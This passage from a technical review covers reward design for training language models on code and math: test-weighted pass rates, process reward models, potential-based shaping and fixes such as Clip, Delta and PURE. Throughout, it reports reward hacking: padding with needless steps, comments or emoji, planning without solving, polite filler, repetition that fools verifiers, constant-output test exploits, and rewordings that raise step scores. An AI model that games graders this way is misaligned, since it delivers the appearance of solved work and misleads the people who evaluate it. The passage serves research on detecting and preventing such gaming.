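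The comparison is somewhat generous, since training on a rewritten copy of a program should make the original more likely. The probe also tracks only one correct program, written by a different model, so it may have missed the policy moving towards a correct solution of its own. Many small changes could also add up over a long run. Still, the result fits the training runs, in which the extra signal did not lead to more solved problems.

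Li and colleagues next measured the effect of each failed program separately in 20 randomly chosen groups. In many groups, some programs pushed the model towards the correct solution and others away from it, so their effects partly cancelled.

To explain this, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one and label why it failed. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small fix. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, ran too slowly, or relied on a rule of thumb that fitted the tests.

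Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage and at least one helpful program had a negative one, so training pushed the model towards the harmful program and away from the helpful one.

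The 36.5% share means that in most problems the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one. The pass rate is therefore an unreliable guide, but it carries some information. The 57.4% figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because a group of 16 counts toward it if just one program of each kind is misplaced.

The labels also depend on a language model's judgement. When Li and colleagues changed the instructions and tried GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of problems in which a harmful program ranked first stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share with opposing pushes was less stable, falling to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4.

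Most of the harmful categories describe honest attempts, so these results are mainly evidence of miscalibration. Programs that fit the tests by pattern-matching may be closer to reward hacking, but the totals do not count them separately.

### Many easy tests and few hard ones

Wang and colleagues, who developed VeRPO, blame the make-up of test suites. They call a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs pass it. Before training, 53% of the problems in TACO had test suites in which over 90% of the tests were easy. Easy tests became even more common as the model improved. They argue that because there are so many easy tests, training favours small gains on them over progress on hard ones.

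In a hypothetical example, a problem has nine easy tests and one hard test, and a group of ten programs is run on them. Seven programs pass all nine easy tests and fail the hard one. Two fail the hard test and three easy tests each. The last program also fails three easy tests but is the only one to pass the hard test. No two programs fail the same easy test, so nine of the ten programs pass each easy test.

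The mean pass-rate reward is 0.82. The program that passed the hard test receives 0.7, which is below the mean, so training makes it less likely. The seven programs that never pass the hard test receive 0.9, so training makes them more likely.

VeRPO gives each test a weight and adds up the weights of the tests that a program passes:

weight of test *j* = exp(−α*ρ*ⱼ) / (*N*ⱼ + δ)

Here *ρ*ⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass test *j*. The numerator is larger for tests that few programs pass, and α, which Wang and colleagues set to 2, controls how much larger. *N*ⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so each test in a large cluster of easy tests counts for less. The tiny constant δ keeps the division stable.

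(To calculate *N*ⱼ, VeRPO goes through every test *i* in the suite, including *j* itself, and adds exp(−(*ρ*ⱼ − *ρ*ᵢ)² / 2σ²). This is 1 for a test with the same pass rate and close to 0 for one with a very different pass rate. The width σ sets how quickly it falls.)

In the example, each of the nine similar easy tests has a pass rate of 0.9, so its weight is exp(−1.8) / 9, or about 0.018. The only hard test has a pass rate of 0.1, so its weight is exp(−0.2) / 1, or about 0.82.

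| Programs | Easy tests passed | Hard test passed | Pass rate | Pass rate minus mean | Weighted reward | Weighted reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 9 | No | 0.90 | +0.08 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Two | 6 | No | 0.60 | −0.22 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
| One | 6 | Yes | 0.70 | −0.12 | 0.93 | +0.70 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the group's mean reward, which comes almost entirely from easy tests (0.81 of the 0.82 in this example). This explanation is slightly incomplete, because a test that every program passes has no effect once the mean is subtracted. Easy tests contribute to the bias when programs differ on them, since each one is another chance to lose credit. Here, one program gains 0.1 for passing the hard test and loses 0.3 for failing three easy ones.

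Giving hard tests more weight would fix this small example even without dividing by *N*ⱼ, but it is not enough for longer suites. Wang and colleagues give a case with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. With difficulty weights alone, the first program scores higher, 13.5 to 10.85. With the division added, the second scores higher, about 0.41 to 0.13.

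The weights may also allow new hacks. Suppose that in the ten-test example, the hard test expects "YES" and the nine easy ones expect "NO". At the weights above, a program that always prints "YES" would earn 0.82, far more than the 0.17 for passing all nine easy tests. A hard test with a wrong expected output would carry the same large weight. VeRPO recalculates the weights for every group, so the trick would earn less as more programs used it. Wang and colleagues do not report seeing it.

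### What the weighting adds in training

VeRPO combines the weighted score with a binary reward for passing the whole suite. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B both in a single-turn setting, where the model writes one program, and in a multi-turn setting, where it gets up to four attempts and sees the test results after each. In multi-turn training, the binary reward shrinks by 5% per attempt to favour solutions that take fewer attempts.

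In the single-turn setting, VeRPO beat GRPO with a binary reward by an average of only 1.26 points over six benchmarks. In the multi-turn setting, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on CodeElo, a set of problems from the contest site Codeforces, where the score rose from 31.61% to 40.44%.

Wang and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. The table gives their multi-turn scores on CodeElo.

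| Partial credit for each attempt | Without reward for full solutions | With reward for full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.41% | 35.75% |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.23% | 35.11% |
| Full VeRPO weights | 37.62% | 40.44% |

The raw pass rate alone did worse than ordinary GRPO with a binary reward, which scored 31.61%. Combining the pass rate with a separate reward for full solutions raised the score to 35.75%. But VeRPO without partial credit scored 34.68%, so about three points of its total gain over GRPO came from its other changes, such as the discount for extra attempts. Raw partial credit added about another point, and the weights added nearly five more.

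The gains were smaller on the other benchmarks than on CodeElo. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the score rose from 30.64% without partial credit to 33.07% with the full method. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeRPO gained more on LiveCodeBench (6.29 points) than on CodeElo (2.86 points).

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

In both studies, the plain pass rate did not reliably beat a binary reward. The studies differ on whether a better-designed version can help.

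Li and colleagues tried two variations with the DeepSeek model, which had reached a pass@1 of 40.6% and a pass@16 of 57.6% with the binary reward alone. Giving harder tests more weight led to 40.4% and 55.3%. Using the pass rate for the first 256 updates and a binary reward for the remaining 512 led to 40.6% and 57.8%. Switching rewards seems to have avoided the usual loss in pass@16, but it brought no real gain over the binary reward alone.

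Unlike VeRPO's, their weighted reward sorted tests into easy, medium and hard before training, did not correct for the number of tests at each level, and had no separate reward for full solutions. The closest version in Wang and colleagues' experiments is the one weighted only by difficulty, without the reward for full solutions. It beat binary GRPO by 3.6 points on CodeElo, but lost by a fraction of a point on LiveCodeBench and also lost on both versions of BigCodeBench, a set of more practical programming tasks. Difficulty weighting alone therefore had mixed results in both studies.

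The number of attempts probably also matters. A program that passes 80% of the tests is a failure if the model gets only one attempt, but with four attempts the model can see which tests failed and repair the program. Scoring each attempt then shows which changes helped. The bug-fixing agents in *SWE-MILE*, which gained from credit for each test they fixed, could also keep working after a partial success.

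The two studies' single-turn results are close. VeRPO's average gain was 1.26 points, while Li and colleagues' weighted reward scored 0.2 points lower than the binary one. Differences this small could come from chance or from the choice of model and problems. All the experiments that isolate the effect of VeRPO's weights used multi-turn training, so the evidence for the weights is strongest in that setting.

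### Grouping and ordering the tests

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, takes its reward from the International Olympiad in Informatics. That contest divides each problem into subtasks with separate points. Xiaomi's researchers had several models attempt each problem, then grouped the tests by how often the programs passed them. They tried two ways of giving points for each group:

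- **Strict.** A program gets a group's points only if it passes every test in that group and in all easier groups.
- **Soft.** The tests in a group share its points equally, and a program gets the points for each test it passes.

Suppose the nine easy tests in the earlier example are worth 0.5 together and the hard test is worth the other 0.5. Under the soft scheme, the program that passed the hard test and six easy ones earns 0.83, while those that passed only the nine easy tests earn 0.5. Under the strict scheme, the program that passed the hard test earns nothing, because it failed three of the easy tests.

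The soft scheme therefore does more to correct the bias towards easy tests, and the strict scheme does more to prevent hacks. Under the strict scheme, a constant answer earns nothing unless it passes every test in the easiest group. *MiMo* compares both schemes with a binary reward in a chart but does not give the scores. Li and colleagues modelled their weighted reward on MiMo's, and they warn that their version may differ because Xiaomi has not published key details.

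*RefineRL* (2026) uses the order of the tests instead. It counts the tests that a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total number of tests, and squares the result. If "YES" and "NO" are equally common and in random order, a program that always gives the same answer passes only one test on average before it fails. With 100 tests, it would usually earn almost nothing, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary pass rate.

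Squaring the share of tests passed means each additional test passed adds more to the reward than the one before. Going from 80% to 100% of tests passed adds 0.36 instead of 0.2. But squaring never changes which of two programs scores higher, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. Stopping at the first failure can create a wrong ranking, because a nearly correct program that fails the first test gets zero.

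### Partial credit as a warm-up

The best evidence that pass rates can help a model learn something new comes from artificial problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DELTA, part of which is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories, so models could not have seen solutions in it before.

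In one family of problems, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO in three ways:

- With a binary reward, the model made no progress, because every program scored zero.
- With a pass-rate reward, it improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with almost no full solutions.
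- With a pass-rate reward first and a binary reward afterwards, it solved fewer than 1% of problems for about 450 more updates. Its success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The warm-up only had to teach the model to solve the problems occasionally. Each update used 768 programs, so even if only one in a thousand was fully correct, about half of the updates would include a full solution, which the binary reward could then reinforce strongly.

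The second run may have stalled partly because partial credit was easy to earn. Each test expects either accept or reject, so a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests that expect a rejection. A binary reward gives that factory nothing. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the model used this trick.

A similar switch brought no gain for Li and colleagues, but their model could already solve many of its training problems, so a binary reward gave it a signal from the start. Their problems also needed many different methods, whereas one idea solves a whole DELTA family. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that in large mixed collections, a model rarely returns to the same hard problem often enough to build on an occasional success.

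A warm-up with partial credit does not always work, even on artificial problems. On a harder Manufactoria family, the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution. The model also mastered the colour-sequence problems without partial credit, by practising on simpler families and then on one that required similar pattern-matching. Practice on an equally difficult family that involved reading colours as numbers did not help.

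## Summed step scores and the incentive to write needless steps

A pass-rate reward can't exceed 1, which a program earns by passing all its tests. A sum of step scores has no such limit, because the model can write more steps.

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) scores each step between 0 and 1, and the total reward is the sum of these scores plus 1 for a correct final answer. A correct solution with four steps that each score 0.9 earns 4 × 0.9 + 1 = 4.6, while a wrong solution with six such steps earns 5.4. The model being trained can also solve the problem and then add useless steps. If each scores 0.13, eight of them add 1.04, which is more than the reward for the correct answer.

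A larger reward for the answer only raises the threshold. If a right answer earns 5, the model needs 39 useless steps instead of eight to match it.

### What happened when trainers added up the scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on such a sum, with a weight of 1 on each step score and 5 on a right answer. They trained their PRM on automatic labels like the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd*.

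During training, the solutions grew much longer and contained many more steps. One response to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence opened with phrases that did not advance the solution, such as "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96). It ended with steps of a single word or emoji, including "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). Its total return was 146.42, which requires at least 142 steps, since no step can score above 1 and a right answer adds 5.

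The PRM scored the opening phrases far too high and the closing phrases low. The closing phrases still raised the return because their scores were above zero.

After one pass through the training data, the model solved 11.16% of the MATH test problems, down from 24.90% before training. A model trained only on whether the answer was right reached 30.58%.

Gao and colleagues also tried simpler fixes. Standardising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, kept accuracy at 29.66% after two passes through the data, but accuracy fell to 12.36% after five. They tested two other fixes without training, by padding a finished solution and rescoring it. With a fixed charge per step, adding nonsense lines such as "Step done." still raised the return. Dividing the scores by the number of steps could still favour a solution that repeated its last sentence.

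*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) similarly reports that the reward rose quickly with two ordinary kinds of step-scoring model, while the outputs became repetitive and accuracy fell.

Agents that use tools can pad their work with needless tool calls. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents that earned a process reward for behaviour such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, they kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. The trainers then reduced the weight on the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agents' average score across three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for agents rewarded only for the outcome, so the process reward had added very little by the end.

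### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The problem is older than language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that rode in circles around its starting point because it earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. The trainer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state is the problem plus everything written so far. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of:

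*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, there is no discounting, and the extra rewards for a solution that passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ add up to:

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*ₜ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If the end state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the problem. The total extra reward is therefore the same for every solution to that problem, long or short, right or wrong, so it cannot change which policy earns the most. With discounting, the sum is γᵗΦ(*s*ₜ) − Φ(*s*₀), and the same argument holds.

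Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the theorem with a short track on which every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward move makes a forward move worth +2, while a backward move is still worth −1. A rider who shuttles between two positions therefore gains 1 point per round trip and has no reason to finish. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position along the track, moving back loses the 3 gained by moving forward, and each round trip loses 2 points.

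The guarantee has conditions:

- **The potential depends on the state.** It can't also depend on which action the model takes next.
- **Every end state has a potential of zero.** *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits this condition for tasks of finite length to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Without it, the leftover Φ(*s*ₜ) favours some endings over others, and a wrong solution could keep the credit for a convincing last step.
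- **Undiscounted tasks must end.** Every policy has to reach an end state eventually.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, individual moves around a loop can still earn positive extra rewards. For example, if Φ is −1 everywhere except at the end, where it is 0, and γ is 0.99, each move that doesn't finish the task earns 0.01 and the move that finishes it earns 1. The discounted extra rewards still add up to exactly 1 under every policy, so looping doesn't increase the total.

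Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward for moving between states does not have this form, the trainer cannot be sure it won't make a worse policy earn the most reward without knowing more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time milestone bonus cannot accumulate, although it can still change which attempts score higher.

A PRM could supply the potential. Klassen observes that a good potential approximates the best policy's expected return from each state. In a math problem, that is roughly the chance of still reaching the right answer, which a PRM trained on completions is meant to estimate. The trainer would then reward changes in the PRM's score and subtract the accumulated credit at the end.

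However, this guarantee also limits how much the extra reward can help. With an exact potential, every rollout for a problem gets the same extra total, −Φ(*s*₀), which cancels out when basic GRPO subtracts the group mean. The extra reward can matter only if the algorithm calculates a separate return for each step. Even then, it mainly serves to make learning faster or less noisy, because it is designed not to change which solutions are best.

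Methods for language models therefore tend to borrow the idea without keeping the full guarantee. *TACO* (2026), a paper on tool use unrelated to the problem set of the same name, rewards the change in the model's ability to answer correctly after using a tool. Because it then applies GRPO's normalisation, it uses the theorem to argue that the reward is sound but claims no guarantee for the whole method. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount depend on the length of each stretch of reasoning, to discourage long passages that make little progress.

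### Clipping scores and taking differences

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs for summed scores. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

step reward = min(PRM score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.5, the step "ready" would lower the return by 0.38, and a step that scored 0.98 would leave it unchanged. Because no step can raise the return, a model can't increase it by adding needless steps.

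The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with a difference:

reward for step *k* = score of step *k* − score of step *k* + 1

The next-to-last step keeps its own score, and the last step gets zero because the answer check already covers it. When the process rewards for a whole solution are added up, the later scores cancel, leaving only the first step's score, which is at most 1.

Delta does not meet the conditions of the theorem on potential-based shaping, though it resembles that kind of shaping. Delta reverses the usual sign by subtracting the later score from the earlier one. That alone would be harmless, because a trainer may set Φ to minus the PRM score. The missing score for the last step would then serve as the zero potential at the end.

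Delta loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping because it applies each score difference one step too early. The difference between the PRM scores of steps *k* and *k* + 1 belongs in the reward for step *k* + 1, but Delta adds it to the reward for step *k*. A step's return therefore includes that step's own PRM score, as Gao and colleagues show in their appendix. In potential-based shaping, the return shifts only by the potential of the text before the step, which the step can't affect.

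The table shows a four-step solution. It leaves out the reward for the answer and uses an assumed potential of 0.5 for the problem before any steps.

| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Delta return from this step on | Potential-based reward | Potential-based return from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
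| 4 (last) | Not used | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Delta therefore bounds the return but can still change which step training favours. Suppose one step scores 0.9 and leads to the right answer half the time, while another scores 0.2 and leads there 60% of the time. With a weight of 1 on the step score and 5 on a right answer, the first has a return of 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and the second has 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2, so training favours the worse step. The damage is limited because a full point of PRM score can outweigh at most a 20-percentage-point difference in the chance of a right answer.

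Delta leaves a small incentive to keep writing. The last step gets no PRM score, so if the chance of a right answer is the same, writing another well-scored step always has a higher return than finishing. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because a good step then also scores zero. Gao and colleagues found training stable with Delta alone, so the incentive seems to have been weak in practice.

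The table gives their results for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always picks its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Right answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With summed PRM scores (after one pass) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
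| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both repairs, Clip and Delta, prevented the collapse. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using the PRM with both repairs changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding only the answer. Sampled accuracy rose for all six, by 1.2 points on average.

The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries barely changed. The PRM seems to have made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

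Some of the gains the paper reports look much larger because they compare trained models with untrained ones. Sampled accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 52.76% to 81.22%, but rewarding only right answers had already raised it to 79.95%.

### Extra lines and comments in code

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, met the same problem with a PRM that scores each line of a program. To label the training data, they cut a program at its middle line and had the policy complete it up to 20 times. If any completion passed all the unit tests, they tried a later cut, and otherwise an earlier one, until they found the first line after which every completion failed. They labeled the lines before it +1, and that line and all later ones −1.

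When the process reward model's scores were used directly, the policy could raise its reward by writing extra lines with positive scores. Each score was therefore divided by the number of lines, which keeps the total between −1 and 1.

The policy could still exploit the average by writing comments. Suppose a program has five good lines followed by five bad ones, for an average of 0. Ten comments added at the top would each get +1, because a correct program can still follow them, and the average would rise to 0.5. Dai and colleagues relabelled comments as 0 in the PRM's training data, which brings the average in this example back to 0.

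The neutral label does not remove the incentive entirely. A program with two good lines and eight bad ones averages −0.6, and adding ten neutral comments raises the average to −0.3. Harmless code, such as unused variables, could still earn +1. Dai and colleagues do not report either trick, and they give no scores for training without the repairs.

They also weighted the PRM at 0.25 for programs that failed the tests and 0.025 for programs that passed, to limit over-optimisation once the model had found a solution. With these weights and the division by length, a failing program earns at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so padding can never make a failing program score higher than a passing one.

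Dai and colleagues also used the PRM to initialize PPO's value network, which predicts the expected reward. This adds nothing to the reward, so the policy can't earn more by writing needless steps. It also resembles potential-based shaping, because in simple settings initializing the value estimates to a potential has the same effect as adding the shaping reward.

The table gives the share of problems solved on LiveCodeBench by two models of similar size.

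| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | Doubao-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Line rewards | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Starting the value network | 29.6% | 28.2% |
| Both | 30.1% | 29.8% |

The line rewards alone added at most one percentage point, or about six of the 612 problems. Both uses together added 2.6 and 1.6 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the combination raised Doubao-Lite's score from 65.1% to 70.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 73.8% to 74.3%.

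The gains depended on how Dai and colleagues chose the PRM's training data. They got the best results by using only failed programs whose beginnings the policy could complete correctly. With a PRM trained on all the collected data, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9%, worse than with no PRM. The PRM helped mainly with responses longer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had a neutral or slightly negative effect on shorter ones.

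Models can also game averages when they choose how to divide a solution into steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes two opposite examples in mathematics. When part of the reward was the average step score, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share marked correct. When the trainers instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into one step, because a single correct step received a reward of 1 while each of ten correct steps would have received only 1/10.

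### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When people use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, since one serious error is enough to ruin an argument. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced PURE, a method that applies the same rule to training.

PURE gives the worst step and every step before it a return equal to the worst score, and gives later steps a return of zero. The return therefore stays within the range of a single score, however many steps the model writes.

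Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5, where a negative score marks an error. The scores sum to 1.4, so the solution looks good despite the error. The table shows the return from each step under both rules, before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

| Step | Score | Return with sums | Return with the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 (error) | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
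| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the rule so that trainers can keep their existing code. It multiplies each score *r*ᵢ by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then adds up the results as usual:

transformed score = *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(−*r*ⱼ / *T*)

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the weight on the worst step approaches 1 and the weights on the other steps approach 0. Cheng and colleagues set *T* to 0.1.

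They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight responses per problem. They trained their PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. It had the best average score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first error in a solution, so the reward hacking that followed was not due to an unusually weak PRM.

With summed step scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score over five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. With the worst-step rule and no answer checks, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and the average reached 49.3. But at update 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Every run that relied only on the PRM eventually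 ended this way.

### Three hacks and a later collapse

Cheng and colleagues traced the hacks to three different parts of the method.

When step scores were summed, the model learned to plan a solution without carrying it out. In one response to a trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and calculated nothing. The last step only said to add up the results. In a nine-step example from training, the first three steps were planning and had returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps had negative returns. Training on this response makes planning more likely and solving less likely. The worst-step rule gave all nine steps negative returns, with the largest penalty on the first incorrect step.

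An early version of the baseline led the model to write its response as one giant step. This baseline subtracted the average step score of the other responses from every step, so responses with more steps lost more. If that average is 0.1, a two-step response loses 0.2 and a ten-step response loses 1.0, even if their total scores are the same. The PRM treated blank lines as the boundaries between steps, so the model learned to stop writing them. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens, using the maximum response length instead of the actual number of steps.

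With the baseline fixed, models trained only on the PRM eventually wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the PRM, which scores steps from left to right without information about whether more steps follow. A polite remark contains no mathematical error, so it can score well.

The worst-step rule probably strengthens the incentive for this last hack. If each step of an honest solution has an independent 95% chance of avoiding a low score, a ten-step solution avoids one only about 60% of the time. A single harmless sentence has just one chance to get a low score. The minimum therefore rewards a model for taking fewer risks rather than for writing more steps, as a sum does, and neither rule rewards reaching an answer.

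Checking answers on a small share of the problems supplied that missing incentive. Cheng and colleagues checked the model's answers against known ones on about 800 of the 8,000 problems and added 1 to the reward for each correct answer. With the worst-step rule, training was then about as stable as with answer checks on every problem.

This protection also had limits. With the weight on the process reward doubled, training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at update 365. Until update 360, only responses with wrong answers were highly repetitive. At update 361, the verifier began to accept some long, repetitive responses as correct, and within five updates the rewards and accuracy dropped sharply.

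Counting repetitive responses as wrong did little to help, because the detector checked for repeated strings of text and the model learned to repeat the same content in different words. The PRM also failed to detect the repetition, because its training data contained no such examples. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a PRM should score writing quality as well as the correctness of each step.

### How much the worst-step rule gained

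On MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems, training with the PRM needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy reached by training on answer checks alone. This does not amount to a 70% reduction in computation, because the trainers also had to run a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the responses. The PRM also depended on a large set of human labels.

The final scores are harder to judge. The next table shows, for each benchmark, how many percentage points the combined reward gained over answer checks alone.

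| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +4.8 | +3.2 | +1.8 |
| Minerva Math | +5.2 | +0.3 | +3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | +4.0 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| AIME24 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +6.7 |
| AMC23 | +5.0 | +22.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | +3.8 | +5.0 | +2.7 |

The paper's best result is an average of 53.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 48.3 for answer checks alone. But 4.5 points of that 5-point gain come from AMC23, a contest with only 40 problems, where the model trained with the combined reward solved nine more. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was about 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which makes the table more likely to include a lucky result on a small test.

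The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence, since it appears in four of the five benchmarks, including the larger ones. But the appendix, which compares values of *T* for the combined reward, lists the same five scores at *T* = 0.1 as the main results list for the PRM alone. One set may be mislabeled, or the shorter run in the appendix may have ended with the same scores by chance. At *T* = 0.01 and *T* = 1, the average was 42.8, a point below the result for answer checks alone, so the method seems sensitive to this setting.

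Later work also found that the worst-step rule only delays hacking. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE to compare a PRM trained on labelled steps with one trained without them. With the labelled PRM as the reward, two of the models began hacking so quickly that the researchers could not evaluate them. For some other runs, they reported the last checkpoint before hacking began. Their unsupervised PRM did better in at least one case, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 4 points higher on three benchmarks than it did when trained with answer checks.

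## Errors that trained step graders miss

Even when a policy can no longer raise its reward by adding steps, it can still do so by writing steps that the PRM scores too highly. How it gets these scores depends on what they measure.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of PRM. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance that a solution will reach the right answer, so they used its score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first step that contains an error, so they used its lowest step score. They edited finished solutions, searched for text that raises the score, and trained a policy on the score alone.

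### Edited solutions

GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit to solutions from *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether a PRM can find the first error. Four of them, such as rewording a step, keep the reasoning intact, so the score should not change. The other four leave the solution and question mismatched or add an unfounded assumption, so the score should fall. The table shows the average change in score for six of the eight.

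| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

These averages, from the appendix, conflict with the paper's main text. Tiwari and colleagues write there that Skywork reliably penalises a mismatched question, typically by about 0.8, and that Qwen largely misses it. But Skywork's average drop was only 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most a fifth of the solutions can have lost 0.7 or more. They also write in an appendix caption that Qwen misses invented assumptions, but its average drop of 0.78 means it caught most of them.

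It is therefore unclear from the paper which PRM misses mismatched questions, but both the text and the averages show that rewording barely changes either PRM's scores and that Skywork penalises invented assumptions only weakly. Some of the low penalties are defensible. In the paper's example, the invented assumption is that two numbers are greater than 20, which may not affect the rest of the solution.

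In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made only edits that keep the final answer the same. They inserted steps that restate earlier ones, reordered independent steps, or added phrases such as "clearly". They tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions to math problems, after adding errors to about half of the solutions they generated. They scored each solution by averaging its step scores.

They measured how far each edit weakened the correlation between score and correctness, and how often it raised a score by more than 10%.

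| PRM | Correlation before edits | Loss from restating | Loss from reordering | Scores raised by restating | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
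| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

(Shihab and colleagues list the Skywork model at 8 billion parameters, whereas Tiwari and colleagues list versions with 1.5 and 7 billion.)

Phrases that express confidence lowered the correlation by at most 0.02. RLHFlow-PRM looks robust mainly because its scores had little connection with correctness to begin with.

Like harmless comments in code, restatements raise an average whenever they score better than the original steps.

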